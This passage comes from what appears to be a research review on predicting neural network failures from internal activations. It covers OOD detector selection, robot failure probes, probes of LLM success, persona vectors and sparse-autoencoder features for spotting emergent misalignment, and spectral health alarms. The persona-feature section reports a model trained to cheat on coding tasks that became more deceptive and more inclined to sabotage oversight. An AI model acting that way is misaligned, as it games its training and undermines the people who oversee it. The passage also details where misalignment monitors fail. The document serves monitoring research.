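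They then used neural collapse to predict which detectors would work. They fitted a predictor on VGG-13 networks and gave it eight collapse measurements from each of a set of ResNet-18 networks, with no OOD data from those networks. It returned a shortlist of about eight scores per network. The table gives the gap between the best score on the list and the best of all 22, in units of detection error:

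| Unknown images | Best single fixed score | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| In between | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Very different | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise the improvement of 55% to 80% over the fixed score. Part of this comes from having eight attempts instead of one, as the random shortlists show. Compared with random shortlists, the improvement is 36% to 65%. A developer also still has to choose from the shortlist. This is still a real success for a representation-level measurement, though it predicts which alarm will work, not whether the network will fail. The advantage didn't extend far beyond convolutional networks. Random shortlists did about as well for 47 ImageNet models and for fine-tuned vision transformers.

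Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, looks for signs of error by breaking the activations of several layers down into frequencies. The "spectral drift" between consecutive layers was 1.9% higher for wrong answers than for right ones, a difference so small that drift alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. A small monitoring network that combines frequency measurements with other statistics averaged 0.79 across three random seeds, but the individual results were 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one of the three monitors did no better than chance. On a ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.52.

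There are other reasons for caution. Removing the part of the monitor that measures the frequencies behind spectral drift raised its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96, so the monitor's performance probably doesn't come from drift. Arunan drew both the training and test examples from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and any overlap would inflate the scores. The comparison methods also did suspiciously badly. Confidence scored 0.505, barely above chance, although probability-based scores did best at this task in the comparison of 22 detectors.

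### Monitors for robots

People supervising a robot need warning of a failure early enough to step in. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In simulation, it completed 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. They trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed attempts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972, while a signal based on how much the robot's actions changed when the image moved slightly performed at chance.

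The probe was trained and tested on the same tasks with the same starting positions, so Mahato and Ren don't present this as a forecast for new attempts. The probe's results could also reflect how long the robot had been working. If a failed attempt contained no obvious error, such as dropping an object, they dated the failure to the moment when time ran out. A probe that detected only elapsed time would do well on those attempts, so a simple step counter would be a useful comparison.

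The same probe reached only 0.689 when the camera image was displaced instead of covered. It also gave an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt with normal images. Some of these may have been justified, since 43 of 100 normal attempts failed, but an operator who gets that many warnings will probably start to ignore them. The probe can give this many warnings despite its high AUROC because an attempt contains many steps, so even a small share of false alarms adds up.

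A monitor that only looked for unusual images would have missed those 43 failures, because they occurred on familiar images. Mahato and Ren also report no failures in 100 attempts with altered colours. An error in the records seems more likely than a harmless shift, because changing the colours would also have had to prevent all 43 of the failures that occurred with normal images.

Mahato and Ren describe two other robot monitors that use different evidence. FAIL-Detect learns to recognize uncertainty without any examples of failure, while SAFE trains a detector on a model's internal features and tests it on new tasks. SAFE's test is closer to what a deployed robot needs, because a monitor that requires examples of failure on a task is of little use the first time the robot attempts it.

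## Measurements of activations in language models

Language models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they give an answer. Predicting failure from their activations before the first word could warn the user and avoid wasting computation on a failed attempt. Activations may also show that further training is teaching a model unwanted behaviors, or that its representations as a whole are deteriorating. In each case, measuring activations is useful only if it has an advantage over testing what the model writes.

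### Predicting success before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem. The probes used activations from the last few tokens (pieces of text) of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers labelled the problems by having each model attempt each one several times. In most of the maths experiments, a problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

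A probe could do well just by recognising types of problem that are usually hard. They therefore trained two baselines that use only the text of the problem: one weighs its words (a standard method called TF-IDF), and the other counts them. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths:

| Test problems | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 competition problems) | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.68 |
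| GSM8K (1,319 school problems) | 0.784 | 0.568 | 0.59 |
| AIME 2025 (30 hard competition problems) | 0.765 | 0.840 | 0.72 |

The probe clearly outperformed the word baseline on the two large sets. The AIME results are weak evidence because the model solved only three of the 30 problems. The probe's lead was smaller on coding problems (0.91 against 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B), and the word baseline did slightly better than the probe for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. So much of the information that predicts failure is already in the wording.

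On AMC competition problems, a success probe predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, better than difficulty ratings based on school students' results did. The probe therefore detects more than whether everyone finds a problem hard.

GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that success becomes harder to predict as reasoning gets longer. Their headline figure, an average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME, falls from 0.78 to 0.64. The separate results are less uniform:

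| Reasoning | MATH | AMC | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.848 | 0.793 | 0.767 | 0.731 |
| Medium | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.660 | 0.600 |
| High | 0.855 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.375 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. The model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems at the high setting, so the AUROC there depends on where the probe ranked the two failures. There is no decline on MATH. The AMC result is much better evidence for the paper's conclusion, since it comes from 2,975 test problems.

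### Moving the probe to other problems

The same work tested probes on datasets they were not trained on:

| Model | MATH, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
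| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.850 | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B loses about five points in each direction. For the models that reason at length, a probe trained on easy school problems predicts poorly on competition problems. The word baseline, trained on MATH itself, scored 0.77 to 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B, so a developer with some labelled MATH problems would do better to train that baseline, which ignores the activations, than to reuse the GSM8K probe. One transfer score, from GSM8K to AIME in Qwen2.5-1.5B, is 1.000, but it depends on the single AIME problem out of 30 that the model solved. All of these datasets are maths, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a maths probe works on code, which would be a much larger shift.

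They also used the probes to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70% lower cost. Most of that saving is available without routing, since the medium setting alone gets 91.4% for $11.78, compared with the router's 91.7% for $10.35. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as routing and slightly cheaper.

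The main advantage of the probe routers over a router based on outputs here is their lower cost. The output-based router chooses the model whose five answers agree most. Its accuracy was 92.4% on MATH, compared with 93.1% for the most accurate probe router, and 95.8% on GSM8K, compared with about 94.5%. But every model has to answer every problem before the output-based router can choose, so it cost $78 on MATH, three times as much as the most accurate probe router.

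### Persona vectors

A model's character can also change during fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A developer who tests the fine-tuned model only on coding could easily miss it.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to detect such changes inside the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic" (given to flattery). Researchers record activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

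**v** = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The projection of an activation **h** onto a direction **v** is **h**·**v**/‖**v**‖, which measures how far **h** lies along **v**. Suppose a layer has two units and **v** is the difference between the mean activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), which is (2, 0). If fine-tuning moves the model's average activation from (1.5, 4) to (2.2, 1), its projection rises by 0.7. The larger change in the second unit has no effect on the projection because the second component of **v** is zero.

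The same vector can give a forecast before any fine-tuning takes place. For a training prompt *x* with the answer *y*, let *y*′ be the answer that the model would give already. The projection difference is

**v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)]

where **a** is the activation for a prompt and its answer. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on something the model would have written anyway changes it very little.

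*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this forecast by ranking training examples, removing some and fine-tuning again. Half the examples in each of its four datasets were harmful or wrong. The projection difference did well when the bad examples resembled the questions used to test for evil, as with bad medical advice, but was unreliable when they were maths solutions with mistakes. A version that saves computation by leaving out *y*′ sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset. A method that uses gradients to estimate how each example would change the weights was more reliable, but took about eight times as long as the projection difference.

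The projections are weakest for maths mistakes, where a forecast would be most useful because nobody reading the mistakes would expect a model to turn malicious.

On a real collection of conversations, the version that uses less compute did better. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the 5% of examples that this version ranked safest. The resulting model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the examples, and its evil score was lower (0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3). Training on less data may explain some of this difference, because the score rose with the amount of data.

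### Monitoring a fine-tuning run

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, using held-out datasets, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. For each model, they fitted a regression on four datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its true rate was above 6%.

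They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets:

| Input and type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector, linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Distance moved in any direction, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
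| Training loss, random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven traits give excellent results with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and so can fit relationships that aren't straight lines. With a linear regression, they are no better than the single persona vector. Models that changed a lot in these runs usually got worse, and the distance a model's activations moved, regardless of direction, also gives a higher AUROC than the persona vector.

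The monitor measures more than how far fine-tuning moves the activations. Nghiem and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all the models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

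The monitor gave almost no advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. This is unsurprising, because the regression learns to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, not a later one. The monitor's advantage is that running 115 prompts without generating answers takes much less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

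It also has to stay close to the conditions it was fitted on:

- On Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger model that it was not fitted on, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%.
- The main runs trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). When all the weights were trained instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
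- Without any examples of harmful advice in the fitting data, it missed 7.6%. Also removing the extreme-sports data raised this to 68%.
- When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor failed, and refitting did not make it reliable.

The last case is a serious limit for anyone who downloads a model and can't be sure that it started out well behaved.

A direction named after a trait can be a poor measure of that trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that the projection on the sycophancy direction hardly changed after one kind of fine-tuning. The direction also barely separated advice that firmly pushed back against the user from advice that did not push back at all, with an AUROC of 0.57.

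### Persona features

Persona vectors require someone to name the trait in advance. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead searched for whatever had changed in the activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features.

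1. Fine-tune GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code.
2. Measure how much each feature's average activation rises on a set of 44 test questions.
3. Take the 1,000 features that rise most, and add each one to the activations of the original model to see whether its answers become misaligned.
4. Subtract the most effective features from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improve.

Ten features passed both tests. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence of predictive power than it seems, because the researchers chose the feature using many of the same models.

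The paper's best evidence of an early warning comes from training on mixtures of good and bad data. The behavioural test began to show misalignment when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the test score was still zero.

This shows that the feature can respond to bad data that is too dilute to change the test score. It doesn't show that the feature rises before misbehavior appears during training, since each mixture produced a separate model. The rise at 5% is a correct warning if those models misbehave in ways that the 44 questions don't reveal, and a false alarm otherwise. Another result suggests that they might. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also had a raised toxic persona feature and scored 0% on the main test, but it was more deceptive and more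 inclined to sabotage oversight on other tests.

Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could elicit it easily. When they repeated the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features that rose most. Someone would then have to inspect those 100 and recognise which ones mattered.

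In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Adding individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering with them also brought misaligned models back to nearly normal rates. This replicates the finding that the features influence behaviour, but it doesn't test whether their activations rise before behaviour changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses another weakness of the original design by extracting its directions before any misaligned model exists.

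### A forecast from answers alone

A developer can also predict broad misbehaviour without looking at activations. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as DIY. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. After the probit transformation that Miller and colleagues used for image classifiers, the misbehaviour rates in a pair of domains fell close to a straight line. For each of 14 pairs, a single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9.

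They then fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. The second figure is lower because the slope varied between models. For one pair of domains, it was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

The line also depends on which layers are trained. For medical and DIY advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Two models with the same rate of unsafe medical answers can therefore differ in how unsafe they are elsewhere. Activation measurements might add most when models look the same in the training domain like this. The baselines of Nghiem and colleagues don't include the rate of bad answers in the training domain, so their results don't show whether activations improve on a forecast from that rate.

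### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Other researchers try to summarise the state of a whole model without choosing a trait or a task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, record the last layer's activation at the end of about 10,000 pieces of text. They calculate the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix and divide each by their sum to get shares *p*. The effective rank is

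effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank is high when the variance is spread evenly. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.4, and three equal eigenvalues give 3. The other measure, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, assuming the *i*-th largest is proportional to *i*^(−α). A high α means that a few directions hold most of the variance.

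In the open model families OLMo and Pythia, the effective rank fell sharply at the start of pretraining, then rose two- to threefold, and then fell again. The training loss decreased almost steadily throughout, so it did not reveal these phases. During the rise, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on a test of factual questions came during the second fall.

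Across the checkpoints of each model, accuracy on science questions correlated with effective rank at −0.62 to −0.89 and with α at 0.54 to 0.84. These correlations have the same weakness as TorRicc's, because checkpoints of one run share a time trend. They also concern a capability that developers can measure directly by testing a checkpoint on science questions.

In one experiment that does involve a shift, Li and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same collection of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on new conversations from that collection, but on a different collection their loss levelled off or rose slightly. Li and colleagues associate this fragility with the later checkpoints' higher effective rank. Pretraining length would predict the fragility just as well, and the association is hard to reconcile with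 the results on science questions, where the same model's rank tended to fall as its accuracy rose. They describe their findings as primarily correlational.

Researchers have also compared finished models by the spectra of their weights, which requires no data. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts the benchmark scores of each of 499 open models from those of the three models with the most similar spectra. This again predicts capability, and it may work partly by finding models fine-tuned from the same original. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) predicts OOD robustness instead. In one group of protein models, the chosen spectral measure had a rank correlation of −0.89 with robustness, compared with 0.15 for the number of weights. But the best measure differs from group to group, and in at least one group it did no better than model size.

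### When a rising rank means damage

The evidence conflicts on whether a monitor should flag low or high effective rank. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), fine-tuning a language model on time series made it worse at predicting text, and its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) instead associates a very high effective rank with poor performance.

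Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, found that damaging a single model, Qwen3-0.6B, could raise or lower measures of rank. Training repeatedly on the same eight examples raised the loss on held-out text by 75% compared with a healthy run and almost doubled the effective rank, from 175 to 329. Too high a learning rate also damaged the model. In that case a related measure, RankMe, fell when Wang subtracted the average activation before calculating it (centred RankMe). Without that step, RankMe rose in two of three runs and fell in the third. A test that treats only a fall in rank as a warning would have rated the worst model as the healthiest.

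The name RankMe can also mislead, because it refers to two different measures. The original uses singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, while Li and colleagues' version uses the eigenvalues themselves. In a middle layer of the undamaged Qwen model, where a single direction held 99.5% of the variance, the original RankMe was about 120 and the eigenvalue version was 1.06. The minimum is 1, so the eigenvalue version could hardly have fallen further, however badly the model deteriorated.

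Wang then tested a spectral alarm that responds to changes in either direction. After 300 steps, Wang split each of three healthy runs, which had different seeds, into one healthy branch and three damaged ones. Wang set the thresholds on the healthy branches of two seeds and tested them on the third, in rotation. The alarm detected all nine damaged branches within 60 steps. Wang compared it with the loss on held-out text, which needs no labels because the next word is the answer. The loss crossed its threshold before the alarm went off in six damaged branches, at the same time in two, and later in one. The alarm also went off on all three healthy branches, while the loss did not cross its threshold on any of them.

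The spectra helped identify the kind of damage, since a rise in centred RankMe came first in the runs with repeated examples and a fall came first in most of the others. But one type of "damage", training on maths problems, made the model better at maths and worse at general text. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants the model for. These experiments used one very small model, so the pattern of rises and falls may differ in larger ones.

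## Attention patterns that reveal which rule a network learned

Effective rank and similar measures summarise a whole model in one number, regardless of its task. When two rules fit the training data, a developer needs a more specific measure, one that predicts which rule the network will follow where the two conflict. Li and colleagues tested such predictions on the bracket-sorting networks described in the first section. They looked for attention patterns with an obvious meaning for the task on in-distribution (ID) strings, then checked each network's answers on strings where the rules conflict. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, from an early version of the project, that they could predict these answers with purely observational tools.

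### Counting and nesting

The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts a string if its depth ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below zero. The two rules disagree about this string:

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

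The sequence has three opening and three closing brackets, so it satisfies the counting rule. It breaks the nesting rule because the third bracket is a closing bracket with no opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues call a bracket with negative depth a violation.

Li and colleagues trained each network on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, using every string five times. Half of the strings were valid under both rules and half under neither. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. They scored a rejection as correct, so a network that counts perfectly gets 0% and one that checks nesting perfectly gets 100%.

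The experiment used 270 small transformers, 15 with different seeds for each combination of depth (one to three layers), attention heads per layer (two or four), and weight decay (three strengths). All of them reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, of which only three scored 100%. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule.

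Another 18 networks followed a rule the experiment was not designed to test. They accepted an OOD string if its first bracket was an opening one, and so scored about 55%. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. They can't have used this rule on ID strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on ID strings only. A forecaster who considered only counting and nesting would have missed this rule.

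### Finding a hierarchical head

In each layer of a transformer, a token's new representation mixes in information from the tokens before it. Attention heads set the weights of that mixture. These networks output their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights that each head assigns to the brackets at that marker.

Let *a*(*j*) be the weight on bracket *j* and *d*(*j*) its depth. A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold *t* separates the violations from the other brackets, in either direction:

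*a*(*j*) ≥ *t* exactly when *d*(*j*) < 0, or *a*(*j*) ≥ *t* exactly when *d*(*j*) ≥ 0

The ID string "()))" has depths of 1, 0, −1 and −2. Suppose a head gives these positions weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40, with the rest of its weight on the markers at the ends of the string. The head tracks depth on this string because a threshold of 0.3 picks out the two violations. If the two middle weights were swapped, it would no longer do so.

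A head that favoured late brackets would also pass on this string, so one success is weak evidence that a head tracks depth. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. In the ID data, all of these strings have unequal counts, because the valid strings contain no violations. All the evidence that a network attends to nesting therefore comes from strings it could have rejected by counting.

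Almost all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise gives more weight to the other brackets:

| String | Final depth | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
|))  (ID) | −2 | Last two brackets | Last two brackets |
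| )(((  (ID) | 2 | First bracket | Last three brackets |
|)(()  (OOD) | 0 | Third bracket | All except the third |

Among networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

On OOD strings, 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on ID strings no longer met the definition, and 25% of the sign-matching heads became violation detectors. One possible reason is that every OOD string ends at depth zero, but an ID string with a violation never does, since its counts would then be equal. Training therefore gives a sign-matching head no examples of strings that contain violations and end at depth zero.

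### Forecasts from the heads

The simplest forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head on ID data will follow the nesting rule on OOD data. Li and colleagues tested it on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the OOD strings. Of the networks with such a head, 96% followed the rule (precision), and 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head (recall). Identifying the heads from the OOD strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have, lowered recall to 53% and left precision about the same.

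The precision slightly overstates how good the forecast is. All 30 of the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay followed the nesting rule, so the forecast couldn't produce a false alarm among them. The cut-off is also lenient, since a network that wrongly accepts 40% of badly nested strings still counts as following the rule.

Uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight, probably explains the missed networks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can handle nested brackets with completely uniform attention. Such a network could count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. A uniform average in the first layer then has the same sign as the depth, so the network can flag every bracket where the depth is negative. A uniform average in the second layer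 gives the share of flagged brackets, and the string breaks the nesting rule if that share is above zero. No head in such a network tracks depth. The method needs two layers, which fits the finding that the one-layer networks failed to learn nesting.

### Networks from unseen training settings

Li and colleagues also compared three forecasts on networks that were not used to fit them. The first was the head rule. The second was a random forest given five statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight and the share that falls on the last tenth of the string. It received the maximum, mean and minimum of each statistic over a network's heads, or 15 numbers in total, none of them defined in terms of depth. The third was a regression given only the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay.

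In the first test, they repeatedly chose 150 of the 270 networks at random for fitting and used the other 120 for testing. In the second, they held out all 30 networks that shared a depth and a weight decay and fitted the forecasts on the rest. They could do this for six of the nine pairings of depth and weight decay, because the others didn't contain both kinds of network. These are the average AUROCs:

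| Forecast from | Random split | Unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

(In these tests, following the nesting rule means belonging to a cluster of networks with similar OOD answers, so the labels may differ slightly from those used for precision and recall.)

On the random split, the training settings alone predict the rule better than measurements of the networks' internals do, so a forecaster has little reason to take those measurements. The split also contains many easy comparisons, because a third of the 270 networks have one layer, and these never have a hierarchical head or learn nesting.

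The second test matters most because it removes this advantage. Within a group of 30, all networks have the same depth and weight decay, so the regression can distinguish them only by the number of heads per layer, which Li and colleagues found had no significant effect on the rule. The regression was therefore almost bound to score near 0.5, even if what it learned about depth and weight decay was correct. The attention measures still pick out the nesting network in about three quarters of pairs, so they contain information beyond the training settings. The published correlations for effective dimension could not establish this for that measure.

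The head rule's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 because the comparisons became harder. Overfitting can't explain the drop, since the rule isn't fitted to other networks. An AUROC of 0.73 is still too low to rely on the head rule alone when a mistake would be serious. None of the three forecasts combines attention with the training settings, so it is also unclear how much attention would add for someone who knows the settings and has seen similar networks.

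The random forest did slightly better than the head rule, but it needs networks whose OOD behaviour someone has already measured. The head rule doesn't need them to determine its direction, because anyone who understands the task would expect attention that follows the nesting to go with the nesting rule.

### Turning statements into questions

A second set of experiments tests the approach on language models. Each model has to turn an English statement into a question, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule), and in the training questions these are always the same word. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the hierarchical rule moves "does" but the linear rule moves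 "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question.

Li and colleagues trained 79 six-layer transformers, each with about 19 million weights, using the training recipe from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). The models have the same architecture and training settings and differ essentially only in their seeds, like D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50. All 79 were perfect on the ID sentences.

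Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes its question. A head counted if it put more than 0.2 of its attention on that auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models, and these models tended to follow the hierarchical rule more often than the other 20 (*p* = 0.007). The difference was in the same direction when Li and colleagues changed either threshold.

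As a yes-or-no forecast, this head had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Those figures imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the hierarchical rule and that 45 of those had the head. The forecast was therefore right for 57 models (72%), slightly better than predicting the hierarchical rule for every model, which would have been right for 53 (67%). In a held-out test with five-fold cross-validation, the head reached an AUROC of 0.76 and the attention statistics 0.72, which is better evidence that the patterns are informative. The approach worked for sentences as it had for brackets, but Li and colleagues had to define a new kind of head for this task.

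The training data can predict which rule a network learns much better than attention does. Qin and colleagues trained models on the same questions but varied a second task, copying statements unchanged. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when no copied statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, but the models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had one. When the two kinds of statement were mixed, the outcome depended on the seed, and some runs swung between the rules during training while their ID accuracy stayed the same. A forecast made from one checkpoint of such a run might not hold for the next.

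Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already looked for internal signs of this rule in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained transformers of different depths on question formation and a similar task with verb endings. Models of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, and sometimes only long after their ID accuracy had stopped improving. They also measured how closely a tree-shaped calculation could approximate the model's own, and this measure was highest at the depth where models learned the rule most often. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention grew in all the models and did not distinguish that depth from the others. But the analysis compares only three depths per task, and depth is a training setting, so it is much weaker evidence for a marker than a comparison of models that differ only in their seeds.

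### Removing the attention patterns

A head's attention pattern can predict whether a network follows the nesting rule even if the head doesn't help carry the rule out. To test whether the heads do help, Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights of every head in the bracket networks with uniform ones. This ablation removes all attention patterns but leaves the other components intact, and Wen and colleagues' result means that a network could in principle still follow the nesting rule afterwards.

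For this analysis, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the OOD strings. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads became less accurate on those strings, as one would expect if the heads help carry out the rule. Networks with sign-matching heads became more accurate. Both types of head predict the nesting rule about equally well, but the sign-matching heads suppress it. Each effect had the same direction when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

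The string "())(()" suggests why removing a sign-matching head could help. Its only violation is the third bracket. Uniform attention gives that bracket as much weight as any other, but a sign-matching head gives it less, which weakens the network's only evidence for rejecting the string.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict in much larger networks, language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Some components reliably promoted the correct closing bracket, others promoted wrong ones, and the models made errors when the faulty components dominated. The paper's steering method raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100%.

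The result for sign-matching heads applies to heads that have this pattern on OOD strings, but the forecasts use heads identified on ID strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their ID heads, the ablation tended to *lower* OOD accuracy for both types, probably in part because some sign-matching heads switch to violation detection. The marker that a forecaster would use may therefore be closer to the mechanism than the most striking result suggests.

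The ablation reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup components that can replace the missing patterns on ID strings but become unreliable on OOD strings. The low correlation may also partly reflect how little ID accuracy changed in any network. Either way, a component that can be ablated without changing accuracy on the ordinary test set could still be very important in deployment.

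Ablating the relevant heads had little effect in the question-formation models. Across the 59 models with at least one such head, OOD accuracy fell by 0.7 points with uniform attention and rose by 0.2 points with average attention. Neither change was statistically significant, and ID accuracy stayed perfect. These heads predict the hierarchical rule but don't clearly support or suppress it. However, Li and colleagues reason that backup components can compensate for an ablated one, so the lack of effect is only weak evidence that the heads play no part. Li and colleagues treat the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

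### Prediction and causal explanation

Li and colleagues argue that prediction and causal explanation are separate aims. They look for structures that let someone simulate a network (predict what it will do with a new input), whereas most circuit researchers look for components that let someone control it. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that a theory is a tool for prediction and can succeed without describing the real causes. On this view, depth-tracking attention is useful if it shows which rule the network has learned, even if the network doesn't use that attention to apply the rule.

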